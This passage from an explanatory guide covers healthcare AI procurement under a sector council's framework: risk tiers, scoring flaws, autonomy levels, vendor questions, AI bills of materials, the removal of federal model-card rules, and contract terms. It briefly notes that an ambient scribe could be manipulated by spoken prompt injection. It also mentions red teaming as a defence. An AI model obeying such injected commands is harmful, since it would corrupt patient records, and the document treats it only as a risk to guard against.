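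These percentages are also a poor measure of quality. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) notes that the depth of evaluation varies and that most hospitals divide responsibility for AI among several parties. The council's matrix would not make those divisions clearer, because accountability in it is shared.

Generative AI, the kind that drafts notes and letters, started later and spread quickly. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 31.5% of 2,174 nonfederal hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. The hospitals responded between April and September 2024, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review. Generative AI has since overtaken predictive AI,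 according to the title of a newer study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

Everson and colleagues also found that hospitals with robust local evaluation of predictive AI were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. So some of the most careful hospitals were waiting while others were already using it, in some cases without complete safeguards.

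According to *Impact of Health Care Policies on Patient Portal Adoption and Engagement*, participation in the survey is voluntary, nearly half of US hospitals take part, and the chief information officer usually fills in the form. That officer can't report AI that the IT department hasn't found, so the survey probably undercounts shadow AI and embedded features.

More recent evidence on governance is less precise. An August report from the firm KLAS Research and the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh hospital group, found wide adoption of AI but significant gaps in strategy, validation, test environments and measures of success, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026).

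### Small and rural hospitals

The council scales down its vendor questions for small and rural organisations but leaves them to adapt the responsibility matrix themselves. The matrix divides accountability among the chief information, security, compliance, privacy and procurement officers, the general counsel and the business owners. In a 25-bed hospital, one manager may hold three or four of these posts. If the same person is both accountable and consulted, the hospital loses the second opinion that the matrix is meant to provide. That manager would also need to take most of the training course, which lasts two full working days.

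Small hospitals are less likely to use AI. Healthcare Dive reports that 56% of rural hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 81% of urban ones. About half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used it, compared with 80% of other hospitals. Becker's Hospital Review gives a wider gap between hospitals that belong to a larger system (86%) and independent ones (37%). An independent hospital has to find its own committee and security chief because it has no parent system to share them.

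A shortage of staff and money would explain these gaps, but the figures measure adoption, not staffing or budgets. The choice of records system may also matter, since 90% of hospitals with the leading records vendor used predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. The figures therefore can't show whether a rural hospital could carry out even the baseline version of the council's process.

The governance guide does better at fitting the work to small hospitals, but they could easily lose its concessions. It suggests that a hospital with fewer than 200 beds may need a formal AI committee only above a threshold, such as five AI systems or a single High or Critical one. But it classes sepsis prediction as high-risk, so a hospital could need a committee because of one sepsis model from its records vendor.

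The sepsis model would trigger a stricter requirement, because the governance guide calls for at least Level 4 governance before a hospital deploys a high-risk system. The guide scores an organisation from 1 (not started) to 5 (optimised) in three areas and takes the lowest score as the overall level. Level 4 involves regular audits and a quarterly update of the list that matches the hospital's controls to the law. A rural hospital that follows this advice may have to leave the model off for years and lose any benefit it offers. Several small hospitals with the same records system could share a committee and much of the review, though each would still need to check how the model performs on its own patients.

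## Deciding whether AI is needed and how much harm a failure could do

In the Health Sector Coordinating Council's process, an organisation completes Phase 0, the justification phase, before it evaluates vendors. The harm rating from this phase determines how closely the organisation questions the vendor and how much it later tests and monitors the tool.

### Does the problem need AI?

The council provides a form for this phase. Staff complete it before they sign a contract, switch on an embedded AI feature, connect patient data, start a pilot or put a model into live use. Including pilots is wise because doctors who get used to a tool during a free trial may not want to give it up.

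Suppose the example hospital's doctors spend 90 minutes every evening finishing their notes. The problem is the time this takes, and an ambient AI scribe is only one possible solution. The hospital could also hire human scribes, shorten its note templates or drop fields that nobody reads. The council wants the organisation to document such alternatives and justify choosing AI over them.

It also calls for the total cost of ownership, which can be much higher than the licence fee. In this hypothetical case, licences for 100 doctors cost $240,000 a year, or $720,000 over three years. Connecting the scribe to the records system costs $80,000, training costs $30,000, and a half-time analyst who tests updates and checks samples of notes costs $60,000 a year. The three-year total is $1.01 million, about 40% more than the licences alone.

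If the scribe saves each doctor 30 minutes a day over 200 working days a year, the hospital pays about $34 for each hour saved. If it saves only ten minutes a day, the hospital pays about $101. Suppose shortening the templates would also save ten minutes a day, for a one-time cost of $50,000, or $5 for each hour saved. The hospital should then shorten the templates first and see how much work is left for a scribe.

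The form also has fields for intended and prohibited uses. The hospital might allow the scribe to draft notes of outpatient visits but prohibit it from suggesting diagnoses or placing orders. The harm rating applies to a particular use of a tool, so a scribe that starts to suggest diagnoses needs a new rating.

The oversight plan names who reviews the output, what they check and when. For the scribe, the doctor who saw the patient could check doses, allergies and negative findings before signing the note the same day. "A clinician will review the output" would be too vague, because it could mean a colleague who never met the patient.

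The form has no field for the alternatives the organisation considered, although comparing them is a main purpose of the phase. Costs belong in a separate business case. The form has boxes for the type of AI, the vendor and the product, so someone who has already chosen an AI scribe can complete it without mentioning alternatives such as templates. A hospital should add a question about the best option without AI and why it falls short.

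The Pan American Health Organization's *AI-GUARD Tool*, developed with the Inter-American Development Bank, also has organisations assess an AI project's strategic value, risks, human oversight and measures against bias before they implement it.

### The four impact tiers

The council defines four tiers by the harm a failure could do and the control that people keep over the AI.

| Tier | Definition | The guide's examples |
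|---|---|---|
| Low | A failure would not affect patient care, safety or significant finances, and users easily spot errors | Word prediction, email autocomplete, meeting schedulers |
| Medium | Errors could affect individual patients or transactions, but people keep full control and review all outputs | Decision support where the clinician decides, help with billing codes, supply forecasts |
| High | The AI substantially influences important decisions, and errors could affect several patients, a department or significant finances | Dosing recommendations, triage systems, automatic denial of suspect claims, models that influence treatment plans |
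| Critical | The AI may decide alone or nearly alone, and a failure could cause serious harm, death or catastrophic losses | Diagnosis without physician review, AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps, organisation-wide staffing systems |

The tiers are separate from a product's regulatory status. An AI scribe that no regulator has reviewed still needs a rating, and approval does not make a device low-risk for the hospital that uses it.

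Some tools fit two tiers. A sepsis alert, which warns staff that a patient may be developing a life-threatening reaction to infection, is Medium if a clinician makes the final decision. But it is also a predictive model that influences treatment, and the guide lists such models as an example of High.

The Medium rating depends on human review, which is less reliable than the definition implies. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's glossary describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite contradictory evidence, as a documented contributor to clinical error. Reviewers can also catch false alarms more easily than misses. A nurse can examine a patient who triggers an alert and find no infection, but if no alert fires for a patient with sepsis, there is no output to review. High therefore suits the sepsis alert better than Medium. The hospital's oversight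 plan should include regular reviews of sepsis cases the alert missed.

### Scoring a tool

Instead of choosing a tier from the definitions, an organisation can score a tool from 0 to 3 on five dimensions and add up the scores. The April guide defines only the ends of the scale, 0 for none and 3 for high. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide uses the same method and defines each score.

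| Dimension | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to patients from an error | None | Indirect | Moderate | High and direct |
| Influence on clinical decisions | None | Informs them | Shapes them | Drives them |
| Autonomy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 or 5 |
| Data sensitivity | None | Limited | Identifiable data, such as PHI | PHI at scale, or highly sensitive data |
| Equity and bias | Minimal risk | Possible | Likely | High impact on a population |

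A total of 0 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 is Medium, 9 to 12 is High and 13 to 15 is Critical.

The scribe might score 2 for patient harm, because a wrong dose in a note can mislead the next doctor. It scores 1 for influence, because it only supplies information, and 1 for autonomy, because a doctor approves each draft. It scores 3 for data, because it uses recordings of whole consultations, and 1 for equity, because it may make more mistakes with some accents. The total is 8, which is Medium.

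The sepsis alert might score 3 for patient harm, 2 for influence, 1 for autonomy, 2 for data and 2 for equity. Its total of 10 would make it High.

The scribe is one point short of High, and the scores depend on judgement. A reviewer who knows that many of the hospital's patients speak English as a second language could reasonably give equity a 2, which would move the scribe to High. If a reviewer could differ by up to one point on every dimension, the total could be anywhere from 3 to 12, which covers Low, Medium and High.

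The form makes such disagreements hard to see. The person requesting the tool proposes the tier and justifies it in one or two sentences, and the form has no field for the five scores. A committee that reads "Medium" can't tell whether the total was 5 or 8. The requester also has a reason to avoid High, which brings more work and delay. Two people, one with no stake in the purchase, could score each tool separately and discuss any dimension on which they differ.

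### What the total hides

The council adds three rules to the scoring. If the score and the written definition lead to different tiers, the higher one applies. If any part of the workflow is High or Critical, the whole use takes that tier. And a tool is Critical, whatever its total score, if it takes clinical actions without human approval, directly makes diagnosis or treatment decisions, or could cause severe harm or death if it failed.

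The next table applies the method to five tools. The scores are illustrative and appear in the order harm, influence, autonomy, data and equity.

| Tool | Scores | Tier by total | Tier by definition | Does a trigger apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient scribe | 2+1+1+3+1 = 8 | Medium | Medium | Yes, read literally |
| Sepsis alert | 3+2+1+2+2 = 10 | High | Medium or High | Yes, read literally |
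| Lookup tool for antidote doses | 3+1+0+0+0 = 4 | Low | Medium | Yes, read literally |
| AI-controlled insulin pump | 3+3+3+2+1 = 12 | High | Critical | Yes |
| Automatic denial of suspect claims | 1+0+3+3+1 = 8 | Medium | High | No |

The lookup tool answers doctors' questions about antidotes from a reference manual. A wrong answer could kill someone, so the tool gets the maximum score for patient harm. But it uses no patient data, takes no action and treats every patient alike, so its total score is the same as a harmless office tool's with a few minor concerns. Adding the scores lets low scores in some categories offset a high score in another.

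The insulin pump has the opposite problem. It gets the maximum 9 points for harm, influence and autonomy, but it would need 4 of the 6 points for data and equity to reach 13, the threshold for Critical. So a device that can kill a patient by acting on its own has a Critical total only if it also raises serious privacy or fairness concerns. Only 21 of the 1,024 possible combinations of scores add up to 13 or more.

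The claims tool scores too low because none of the five dimensions covers financial harm. The written definitions include both financial and operational harm, so a score can't replace those definitions for billing, staffing or supply tools.

According to the glossary, a tier should reflect whether the affected decisions can be reversed, which populations they affect and how much the work depends on the model, but the scores don't separately count reversibility or dependence. They also leave out how likely a failure is, so a clinical tool that makes a dangerous error once a year can get the same score as one that makes it every day. The governance guide includes a short safety assessment that rates the severity and likelihood of each hazard. A hospital could attach it to the form for any tool that scores 2 or 3 for patient harm.

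### Do the overrides go too far?

The rules correct the worst results, raising the pump from High to Critical and the claims tool from Medium to High. The rules are essential to the method, but a hospital that copied only the scoring table into a spreadsheet would lose them. The governance guide also omits them, reprinting the scoring without the triggers or the rule that the higher tier applies.

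The trigger for severe harm overcorrects, because failure of almost any clinical tool "could" cause severe harm in some circumstances. A missed sepsis alert could kill a patient, and so could a scribe that leaves out a penicillin allergy. Read literally, the trigger makes the scribe, the sepsis alert and the antidote lookup all Critical. It would also raise to Critical the council's own examples of High, such as dosing recommendations and triage, and much of the decision support that the council places in Medium.

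Most clinical AI would then be in one tier. If a hospital rates eighteen of its twenty clinical tools Critical, the ratings no longer help it decide which tool to examine first. Staff may also treat the Critical requirements as paperwork, and would then give the ventilator no more attention than the scribe.

A hospital could narrow the trigger to failures that could cause severe harm before anyone can realistically step in. The insulin pump would remain Critical. The scribe would be Medium based on its total, because the doctor reads each note before signing it. The sepsis alert would be High, as long as nurses still watch patients it has not flagged. The antidote lookup is harder to rate, because a doctor treating a poisoned child may have no time to check the answer. It should be at least High, and Critical if the hospital has removed the printed manual.

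This reading differs from the council's wording, so a hospital that adopts it should write it into its policy. The hospital also has to assess honestly whether people step in. If doctors sign most drafts within a few seconds, it should no longer count their review in the scribe's favor.

### The quick triage

The council also offers seven questions for a faster rating. Four cover financial risk, whether errors could delay or misdirect care, whether the tool writes content for the medical record, and whether it affects access to services. The other three cover human review, whether outside parties handle personal data, and whether the tool is updated often or uses a model that can't be explained.

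The questions are useful, but the guidance for turning answers into tiers is not. Its only possible results are "Medium+", High and Critical, so even a meeting scheduler can't be rated Low. Every result depends on financial risk, but the guidance doesn't use the answers about delayed care, content for the record or access to services.

The scribe matches none of the three descriptions. Medium+ requires full review and no outside storage of patient data, but the scribe's vendor stores recordings. High requires limited human intervention, but a doctor reviews every note. Critical requires high financial risk as well as diagnosis or treatment without clinical review, so an autonomous diagnostic tool with only moderate financial risk would not match it either. Hospitals can use the seven questions to start a discussion and then take the tier from the written definitions.

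### What each tier adds

The form lists the controls for each tier, and each tier also includes those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Controls |
|---|---|
| All tools | Documented intended and prohibited uses; the vendor's list of AI components and third parties; security and privacy review; user training; human oversight plan; downtime plan |
| Medium adds | Validation plan; monitoring plan; contract terms on AI updates and incident notification |
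| High adds | Formal evaluation results for the intended use; bias assessment and fairness monitoring; tested fallback procedures; full vendor questionnaire |
| Critical adds | Documented clinical safety case; consideration of independent validation; confirmed regulatory pathway; monitoring with alerts and escalation playbooks |

A clinical safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a tool is safe enough for its intended use. The requirement for independent validation is weaker than it looks, because an organisation can meet it by considering such validation and deciding against it.

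With a total of 8, the scribe needs a validation plan, but the form doesn't require a bias assessment until the total reaches 9, even though the scribe may have the same trouble with accents at either score.

A worse case is a scheduling model that double-books patients it expects to miss appointments. If poorer patients miss more appointments because they lack transport, the model will give them the most crowded slots. It might score 1 for harm, 0 for influence, 2 for autonomy, 2 for data and 3 for equity. The total of 8 is Medium, so the tool doesn't need a bias assessment even though it has the maximum equity score. A hospital could fix this by tying some controls to individual scores, for example by requiring a bias assessment for any tool that scores 2 or more for equity.

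The governance guide adds controls for High and Critical tools. These tools need independent security testing that includes attacks specific to AI. They also need an AI bill of materials (AI BOM), a structured list of the models, data sources, software and outside services in the product. Before deployment, after major updates and at least once a year, they need red teaming, where testers try to make the AI leak data or produce harmful output.

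The governance guide's model policy sorts tools differently again. Its criteria for Critical include life safety, regulation by the FDA and "large-scale PHI", but it doesn't specify whether a tool must meet one or all of them. If one is enough, the scribe could be Critical for its recordings alone, although the scoring method in the same document makes it Medium. The policy also calls for annual reassessment of Critical and Moderate tools and "biannual" reassessment of High ones. The hospital would therefore reassess High tools more often than Critical ones if "biannual" means twice a year, or less often than Moderate ones if it means every two years. A hospital should choose one set of tiers, preferably the April guide's, and set its own reassessment dates.

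### Autonomy levels

An impact tier describes the harm a failure could do, while an autonomy level describes how much the AI decides without a person. In a preview of the council's plans, DHInsights described the autonomy scale as a way to match human supervision to a system's risk. The governance guide has five levels:

- Level 1, assisted: the AI supports a person who keeps full control, as with spell check or clinical alerts.
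- Level 2, augmented: the AI does complex work, such as flagging anomalies on scans, and a person must approve any action.
- Level 3, partial autonomy: the AI carries out decisions within set limits while a person supervises, as with a triage bot.
- Level 4, conditional or high autonomy: the AI acts independently and passes only exceptional cases to people, as in automated supply ordering.
- Level 5, full autonomy: the AI works without human oversight, which the council calls theoretical in clinical care.

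The scribe is at Level 2. The sepsis alert could be at Level 1 because it is a clinical alert, or at Level 2 because it flags patients much as the radiology tool flags scans. Its total would be 9 or 10, both of which are High.

A system's autonomy level often doesn't match its risk tier. A Level 4 system that reorders gloves may do little harm when it fails, while the antidote lookup is dangerous even at Level 1. A hospital that bases its safeguards on autonomy alone would supervise the glove system more closely than the antidote lookup.

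The council's documents also number and describe the levels differently. The glossary's scale runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. The glossary defines a human "out of the loop" as one who cannot intervene, and links conditional autonomy to a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. The governance guide places humans "out of the loop" at Level 4, which it calls conditional, even though the AI still passes them exceptional cases. The two parties to a contract could therefore interpret "Level 4 oversight" or "a human on the loop" differently. The contract would be clearer if it stated who can stop the AI, how quickly, and whether they can do so before it acts.

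Neither scale accounts for what an AI can do with its access to other systems. The governance guide considers this separately for agentic AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out a series of actions. It warns that a Level 2 system that can operate other software may be more dangerous than a Level 3 system that can't.

Suppose the scribe's vendor adds a feature that orders blood tests mentioned in the consultation. If the doctor approves each order before it is sent, the scribe stays at Level 2. If the scribe sends the orders and the doctor reviews them that evening, it rises to at least Level 3, because a later review can't undo a test already done. It also becomes Critical because it takes clinical actions without prior human approval. The governance guide would require a person to approve every consequential action by such a tool, so the hospital would have to restore the approval step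 or leave the feature off.

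## Questioning the vendor

In Phase 1 of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide, a hospital combines two checks on the vendor before negotiating a contract. The ordinary supplier check covers the vendor's finances, security certificates, insurance, reputation and data storage locations, and its willingness to sign the hospital's business associate agreement (BAA). The AI check covers the training data, the model, possible attacks on the model, and the vendor's own suppliers.

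An AI scribe vendor could easily pass the ordinary check and still be a poor choice. It may have sound accounts and satisfied auditors but never have measured how often its scribe mishears patients with strong accents. A start-up might test its scribe carefully but have only eight months of cash left.

At the end of the phase, the hospital should have a scorecard, a list of unmet requirements, and a recommendation to approve the vendor, approve it with conditions, or reject it. Appendix G lists the council's questions but doesn't explain how to score the answers. A hospital can partly solve this by deciding, before it reads any answers, which ones would rule a vendor out. For the scribe, these might be a refusal to sign a BAA or to name the company behind the language model.

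### The three question sets

Appendix G contains 101 questions. Seven are for the staff who want the tool, and they cover mostly the same topics as Phase 0. One of them asks which alternatives without AI the staff considered, a question missing from the justification form. Another 25 are standard questions for any vendor, on topics such as data access, penetration tests and audit logs. The last 69 are specific to AI.

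The 94 vendor questions come with about 270 follow-up prompts. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each answer would need nearly 16 hours per vendor. Some of that time is wasted because the AI questions repeat two standard questions word for word, one on deleting data after the contract ends and one on who owns the data. They also repeat a third, on warranties, almost unchanged.

The 69 AI questions run as one long list. The table sorts 32 of them by what the answers reveal.

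| Subject | AI questions | What the hospital could learn about the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Data origins | 5–8, 10, 11 | Whether the vendor trained its model on real consultations, and whose |
| Bias | 12 | Whether errors are more common for some accents or age groups |
| Security | 9, 19–23, 38 | Whether someone in the room could change the note by speaking commands to the model |
| Subcontractors | 24, 51–58 | Which company runs the language model, and what happens if its service fails |
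| Explainability | 13, 35–37 | Whether a doctor can trace a sentence in the draft back to the words in the recording |
| Clinical evidence | 17, 40–42, 44 | Whether anyone has studied the scribe's errors in real clinics |

The other 37 questions deal mostly with the vendor's governance, human oversight, updates, incidents and liability. Several ask whether the vendor has a framework, a set of principles or an ethics board. Almost any vendor can say yes to these questions, and the answer will rarely affect the purchase.

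Only one question is specifically about bias, but it is a good one. It covers the vendor's method, its results, its attempts to reduce bias and any known differences between groups. A hospital that shortens the list should be careful not to drop this question by accident.

In Question 16, the vendor rates the harm a failure could do, from Low to Critical. The vendor has a reason to choose a low rating, but the hospital can compare it with its own rating, which it should already have from Phase 0. If the vendor chooses Low and the hospital chose Medium, the hospital can ask which failures the vendor left out.

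### Choosing questions for a small hospital

The council recommends essential questions for every AI vendor, an enhanced set for tools in the Medium and High impact tiers, and a comprehensive set for Critical ones. But it also advises small and rural organisations to focus on the essential questions, whatever they buy. These two rules conflict when a rural hospital buys an AI-controlled insulin pump, which is Critical. The justification form is also inconsistent with the first rule, because it requires the full questionnaire for High tools as well. The impact tier is a better basis than hospital size for choosing the questions, since the pump can kill a patient in a hospital of any size.

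A bigger problem is that Appendix G doesn't mark any question as essential, enhanced or comprehensive. The small hospitals that most need a short list have to read all 94 questions and make one themselves.

One way to do this is to keep a question only if a bad answer would change whether the hospital buys the tool, what it demands in the contract or how it uses the tool. A 25-bed hospital that wants an ambient scribe might choose these ten, shortened here from the council's wording:

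| Question | Number | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Will you sign a BAA, and do BAAs cover your subcontractors? | Standard 2 | Without a BAA, the hospital can't lawfully send the vendor its recordings |
| Which outside models and services do you use? | AI 51 | The hospital needs the names to know whether a breach elsewhere affects it |
| Do you train models on PHI? | Standard 3 | Traces of a conversation may survive in a model after the vendor deletes the file |
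| How long do you keep customer data, including logs? | Standard 10 | Stored transcripts are valuable to thieves |
| How did you train, test and validate the model? | AI 5 | Tests in quiet rooms say little about an emergency department |
| How have you assessed and reduced bias? | AI 12 | The scribe may work badly for some of the hospital's patients |
| How do you prevent prompt injection? | AI 21 | Anyone within range of the microphone can speak to the scribe |
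| What happens when the AI fails or makes an error? | AI 15 | Doctors need to know whether the scribe flags passages it couldn't hear |
| How do you update the product? | AI 48 | A new model can make earlier test results worthless |
| What is your plan for a security breach? | Standard 17 | The hospital depends on the vendor to find out that its data is gone |

The list omits model theft because it is mainly the vendor's problem, and FDA clearance because the council treats ambient listening tools as outside FDA regulation. It also omits explainability, because a doctor who has just seen the patient can judge a draft note without knowing how the model produced it. Explainability would be one of the first questions to add for the sepsis alert, because a nurse can't easily judge a risk score without knowing which measurements raised it.

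Some purchases will need more than ten questions. If the vendor is a young company, for example, the hospital should also ask about its finances, which are part of the council's ordinary check but not its 94 questions.

### Answers the hospital can check

A long questionnaire does little good if the hospital accepts vague answers. The next table gives invented answers to four of the questions.

| Question | An answer nobody can check | An answer the hospital can check | The document to request |
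|---|---|---|---|
| Do BAAs cover your subcontractors? | "All our partners comply with HIPAA." | The vendor names the model developer and gives the date of their BAA | The signed BAA between the two companies, with prices blacked out |
| How did you test the model? | "Our notes are 98% accurate." | Two doctors compared 400 drafts with the recordings and found a wrong drug or dose in 12 | The test plan and the validation report |
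| How have you assessed bias? | "We are committed to fairness." | The vendor gives error rates for each accent group and the number of consultations in each | The full results of the bias assessment |
| How long do you keep our data? | "Only as long as necessary." | The vendor keeps audio for 30 days and transcripts for 90, and the model developer keeps nothing | The retention schedule, and an independent audit report that covers deletion |

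The vendor claims 98% accuracy but hasn't defined an error. If it means that 98% of words are correct, a 400-word note would contain eight wrong words on average, and one of them might be the dose. If it means that 98% of notes have no serious error, the result is much better.

The number of consultations in the test matters too. Suppose the vendor tested 40 consultations with Spanish-accented patients and found serious errors in two, or 5%. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 17%, so the scribe could be excellent or dangerous for these patients. If the vendor found serious errors in 20 of 400 consultations, the rate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to about 3% to 8%.

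The BAA shows that the model developer has accepted a duty, but it isn't proof that the developer obeys it. An audit report covers only the controls that the auditor examined, so the hospital has to check that these include deletion and that the report covers the servers that hold its recordings. The validation report describes the vendor's test sites rather than the hospital's own wards.

The council also wants the hospital to talk to existing customers and look for past incidents, including model failures and recalls. Vendors tend to suggest their happiest customers, so a hospital will probably learn more from one it finds itself, ideally of similar size and with the same records system. It will probably also learn more by asking specific questions, such as what went wrong after the last update.

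### The minimum evidence

The Health Sector Coordinating Council lists five kinds of evidence that a buyer should get from the vendor during Phase 1 as a minimum:

- a description of the system and its intended use
- a risk classification and an assessment of how critical the system is
- plans and results for verification and validation tests
- baselines and thresholds for the model's performance
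- a version history that links each version to the changes in development

Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it serves its intended use. An AI scribe can pass verification but fail validation. For example, its specification might require a draft note within 60 seconds that mentions every drug in the conversation. The scribe might do this reliably but write notes so long that doctors skim them and miss the mistakes.

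The hospital can later compare its own results with the vendor's baselines and thresholds. For example, the vendor might record at the time of purchase that 3% of drafts had a serious medication error, and that it would investigate if the rate reached 5%. The version history shows whether the vendor tested the version it is selling. A vendor that tested version 4 and now sells version 6 should explain what changed.

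The five items don't include security tests or a bias assessment, so a vendor could supply the whole minimum without mentioning prompt injection or accents. At the end of the same appendix, the council adds security test results, plans for monitoring drift, and documentation of how people can override the AI. Its sample contract clause on validation also includes training data, bias results and, for clinical AI, clinical studies. A hospital would do better to request the items in that clause from the start, since it has more bargaining power before it signs.

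For products the FDA regulates, the council wants the amount of testing to match the AI's role in decisions. The same principle makes sense for products the FDA doesn't regulate, so a meeting scheduler probably doesn't need a validation report.

### The AI bill of materials

In its glossary, the Health Sector Coordinating Council compares an AI bill of materials (AI BOM) to a nutrition label. An ordinary software bill of materials lists the code components in a product. An AI BOM also lists the name, version and provider of each underlying model, the origin of the training data, the outside services the product calls, the hosting, the subcontractors that process data, and known limitations.

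For the scribe, a short one might look like this. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Scribe 5.2; list updated 1 October 2026 |
| AI features | Transcription and note drafting are on; billing-code suggestions are installed but off |
| Speech model | The vendor's own, version 3.4 |
| Language model | A named developer's general model, with the exact version |
| Training data | Speech model: 20,000 hours of licensed recordings, mostly US English. Language model: the developer does not disclose its data |
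| Software libraries | In the attached software bill of materials |
| Outside services | The model developer receives transcripts but no audio |
| Hosting | A named cloud host's data centres in two US states |
| Subcontractors with access to data | The cloud host, the model developer and a technical support firm |
| Known limitations | The vendor has not tested the scribe with interpreters or small children |

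The hospital could learn from even this short list that a support firm can open patients' transcripts, that the product contains a feature that could change the hospital's billing if switched on, and that a paediatric clinic would have to do its own tests. The entry on undisclosed training data also helps, because it shows the limits of the vendor's own knowledge.

The council's definition leaves out the vendor's instructions to the language model, which can change the notes as much as a new model would. If the vendor adds "keep the note under 200 words", the scribe may start omitting negative findings while every entry in the table stays the same. A hospital could ask the vendor to give the instructions a version number and include it in the list.

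Two open formats let computers read such lists. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. A common format helps a large hospital group more than a clinic with three AI tools, where staff can read the lists as PDFs. After a breach at a model developer, the hospital group could search lists covering 150 products in seconds.

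The council doesn't seem to expect every vendor to have an AI BOM. In Phase 1 it accepts "equivalent documentation" that describes the model, its training data, its dependencies and its outside services. But in the glossary it calls an AI BOM "required" for High and Critical systems and says the vendor must deliver one under the contract. Since the process is voluntary, "required" can only mean that a hospital following the council's advice should insist on one.

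The two positions are compatible if the hospital requires specific contents but not a specific format. It could accept any document that fills in all the fields and, for a High or Critical tool, write its delivery and updates into the contract. The scribe is rated Medium and doesn't need a formal AI BOM, but the justification form calls for a list of AI components and third parties for every tool, so the vendor should still supply most of the same information.

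### What federal rules made developers disclose

Hospitals have had a federal source of this information for some AI tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office that was for a time called ASTP, runs a certification programme for health records software. The programme is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes.

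In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) required developers of certified software to give users 31 facts, called "source attributes", about each predictive tool they supplied with it, such as a sepsis alert. Developers had until the end of 2024 to comply. Many people call the resulting description a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the facts: who developed and funded the tool, what it produces, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic or social information. Developers had to write the description in plain language, make it available to users within the software, and manage the tools' risks.

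The duty covered only tools that came with certified software, so it generally didn't cover an AI scribe from a separate vendor. Developers also wrote the descriptions themselves, and certification didn't establish that a sepsis model worked.

In December 2025, HHS proposed removing 34 of the 60 criteria in ONC's health IT certification programme and revising seven others, according to ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the model card requirements. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 26 October 2026. ONC backed away from many of its proposals and removed only 14 criteria, as Vaidya reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it still removed the model card requirements. The disclosure and risk-management duties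 end on 28 December 2026, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

In the final rule, ONC argues that fewer requirements will leave developers more time for their customers' needs. It also expects easier certification to attract more competitors and give hospitals more choice. ONC dropped the model cards partly because clinicians rarely opened them during care, Nonalgorithmic reports. The office also thought that the cost of compliance discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When it proposed the change, ONC also cited a lack of evidence that the cards were clinically useful and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

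HHS estimates savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule, which is little help in estimating what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of records software, welcomed several of the changes without mentioning the model cards.

Most of the public comments opposed the removal. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) commented only on this part of the proposal and called transparency "the building block for accountability". According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters pointed out that the main readers of model cards were the hospital teams that buy tools and oversee their safety.

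That objection is strong. A nurse on a night shift has no time to read about training data, so it would be odd to judge the cards by whether she does. A purchasing committee needs to read a card only before it approves the tool and when the tool changes. ONC's argument about the FDA is also incomplete, because many decision-support tools inside records systems don't go through the FDA's device review. A hospital that uses a tool must comply with the nondiscrimination rule, and it needs information from the developer to do so.

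The best argument for the change is that hospitals can still ask developers for the 31 facts. A large hospital group can require them in its contract and may get better answers than the federal form produced, but a 25-bed hospital has less power to insist. The change also might not save developers much work. If 500 hospitals each send a developer their own questions, and each set takes two hours to answer, the developer spends 1,000 hours providing information it could have published once.

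Some developers may continue to publish the information. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil, 2026) reports that Epic, a large maker of records systems, has promised to do so voluntarily. Epic could withdraw that promise, and smaller companies may not have made one.

Before 28 December, hospitals should save the model cards for the predictive tools they already use. The sepsis model in the example hospital's records system never went through Phase 1, and its card may be the best available description of how the developer tested it.

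The council published its questions before the final rule, and they cover most of what the cards contained. One exception is funding. None of the 94 questions asks who paid for a tool's development or whether the vendor earns more when the tool gives certain answers.

How a vendor makes its money can matter a great deal for tools that decide on coverage or payment. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help to review requests for treatment and receive part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the figure to 84%, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payments influenced the AI, since a system that approved only the clearest cases and passed the rest to people would produce the same pattern. But an insurer or hospital that buys such a tool should know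 how the vendor is paid, and it will have to add that question itself.

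## Negotiating the contract and the privacy agreement

A vendor's answers to the Phase 1 questions are hard to enforce unless the contract includes them. In Phase 2, the hospital negotiates a commercial contract and, if the vendor will handle PHI, a BAA. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers the standard versions of both insufficient for AI.

An ordinary software licence suits a product that stays the same until the customer installs a new version. But the vendor of an ambient scribe can change the language model on its own servers, and under an ordinary licence the hospital may have no right to be told about the new model, test it or go back to the old one. The scribe can also get worse without a model change, for example when a clinic starts to see patients with unfamiliar accents. A standard BAA limits what the vendor may do with PHI, but many BAAs let the vendor strip out identifying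 details and keep the rest. HIPAA doesn't protect properly de-identified data, so the vendor could then train a model on it.

The council provides sample wording for 17 commercial clauses. Its nine provisions for the business associate agreement (BAA) are mostly drafting instructions, although five introductory paragraphs are ready to copy. The council notes that its authors are not practising lawyers. Some of the wording would hurt a hospital that used it unchanged. Clause 1, for instance, allows live use after a successful pilot only with the vendor's written approval. The hospital should decide whether the pilot succeeded, so it should change the clause to require its own approval instead of the vendor's.

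### Training on the hospital's data

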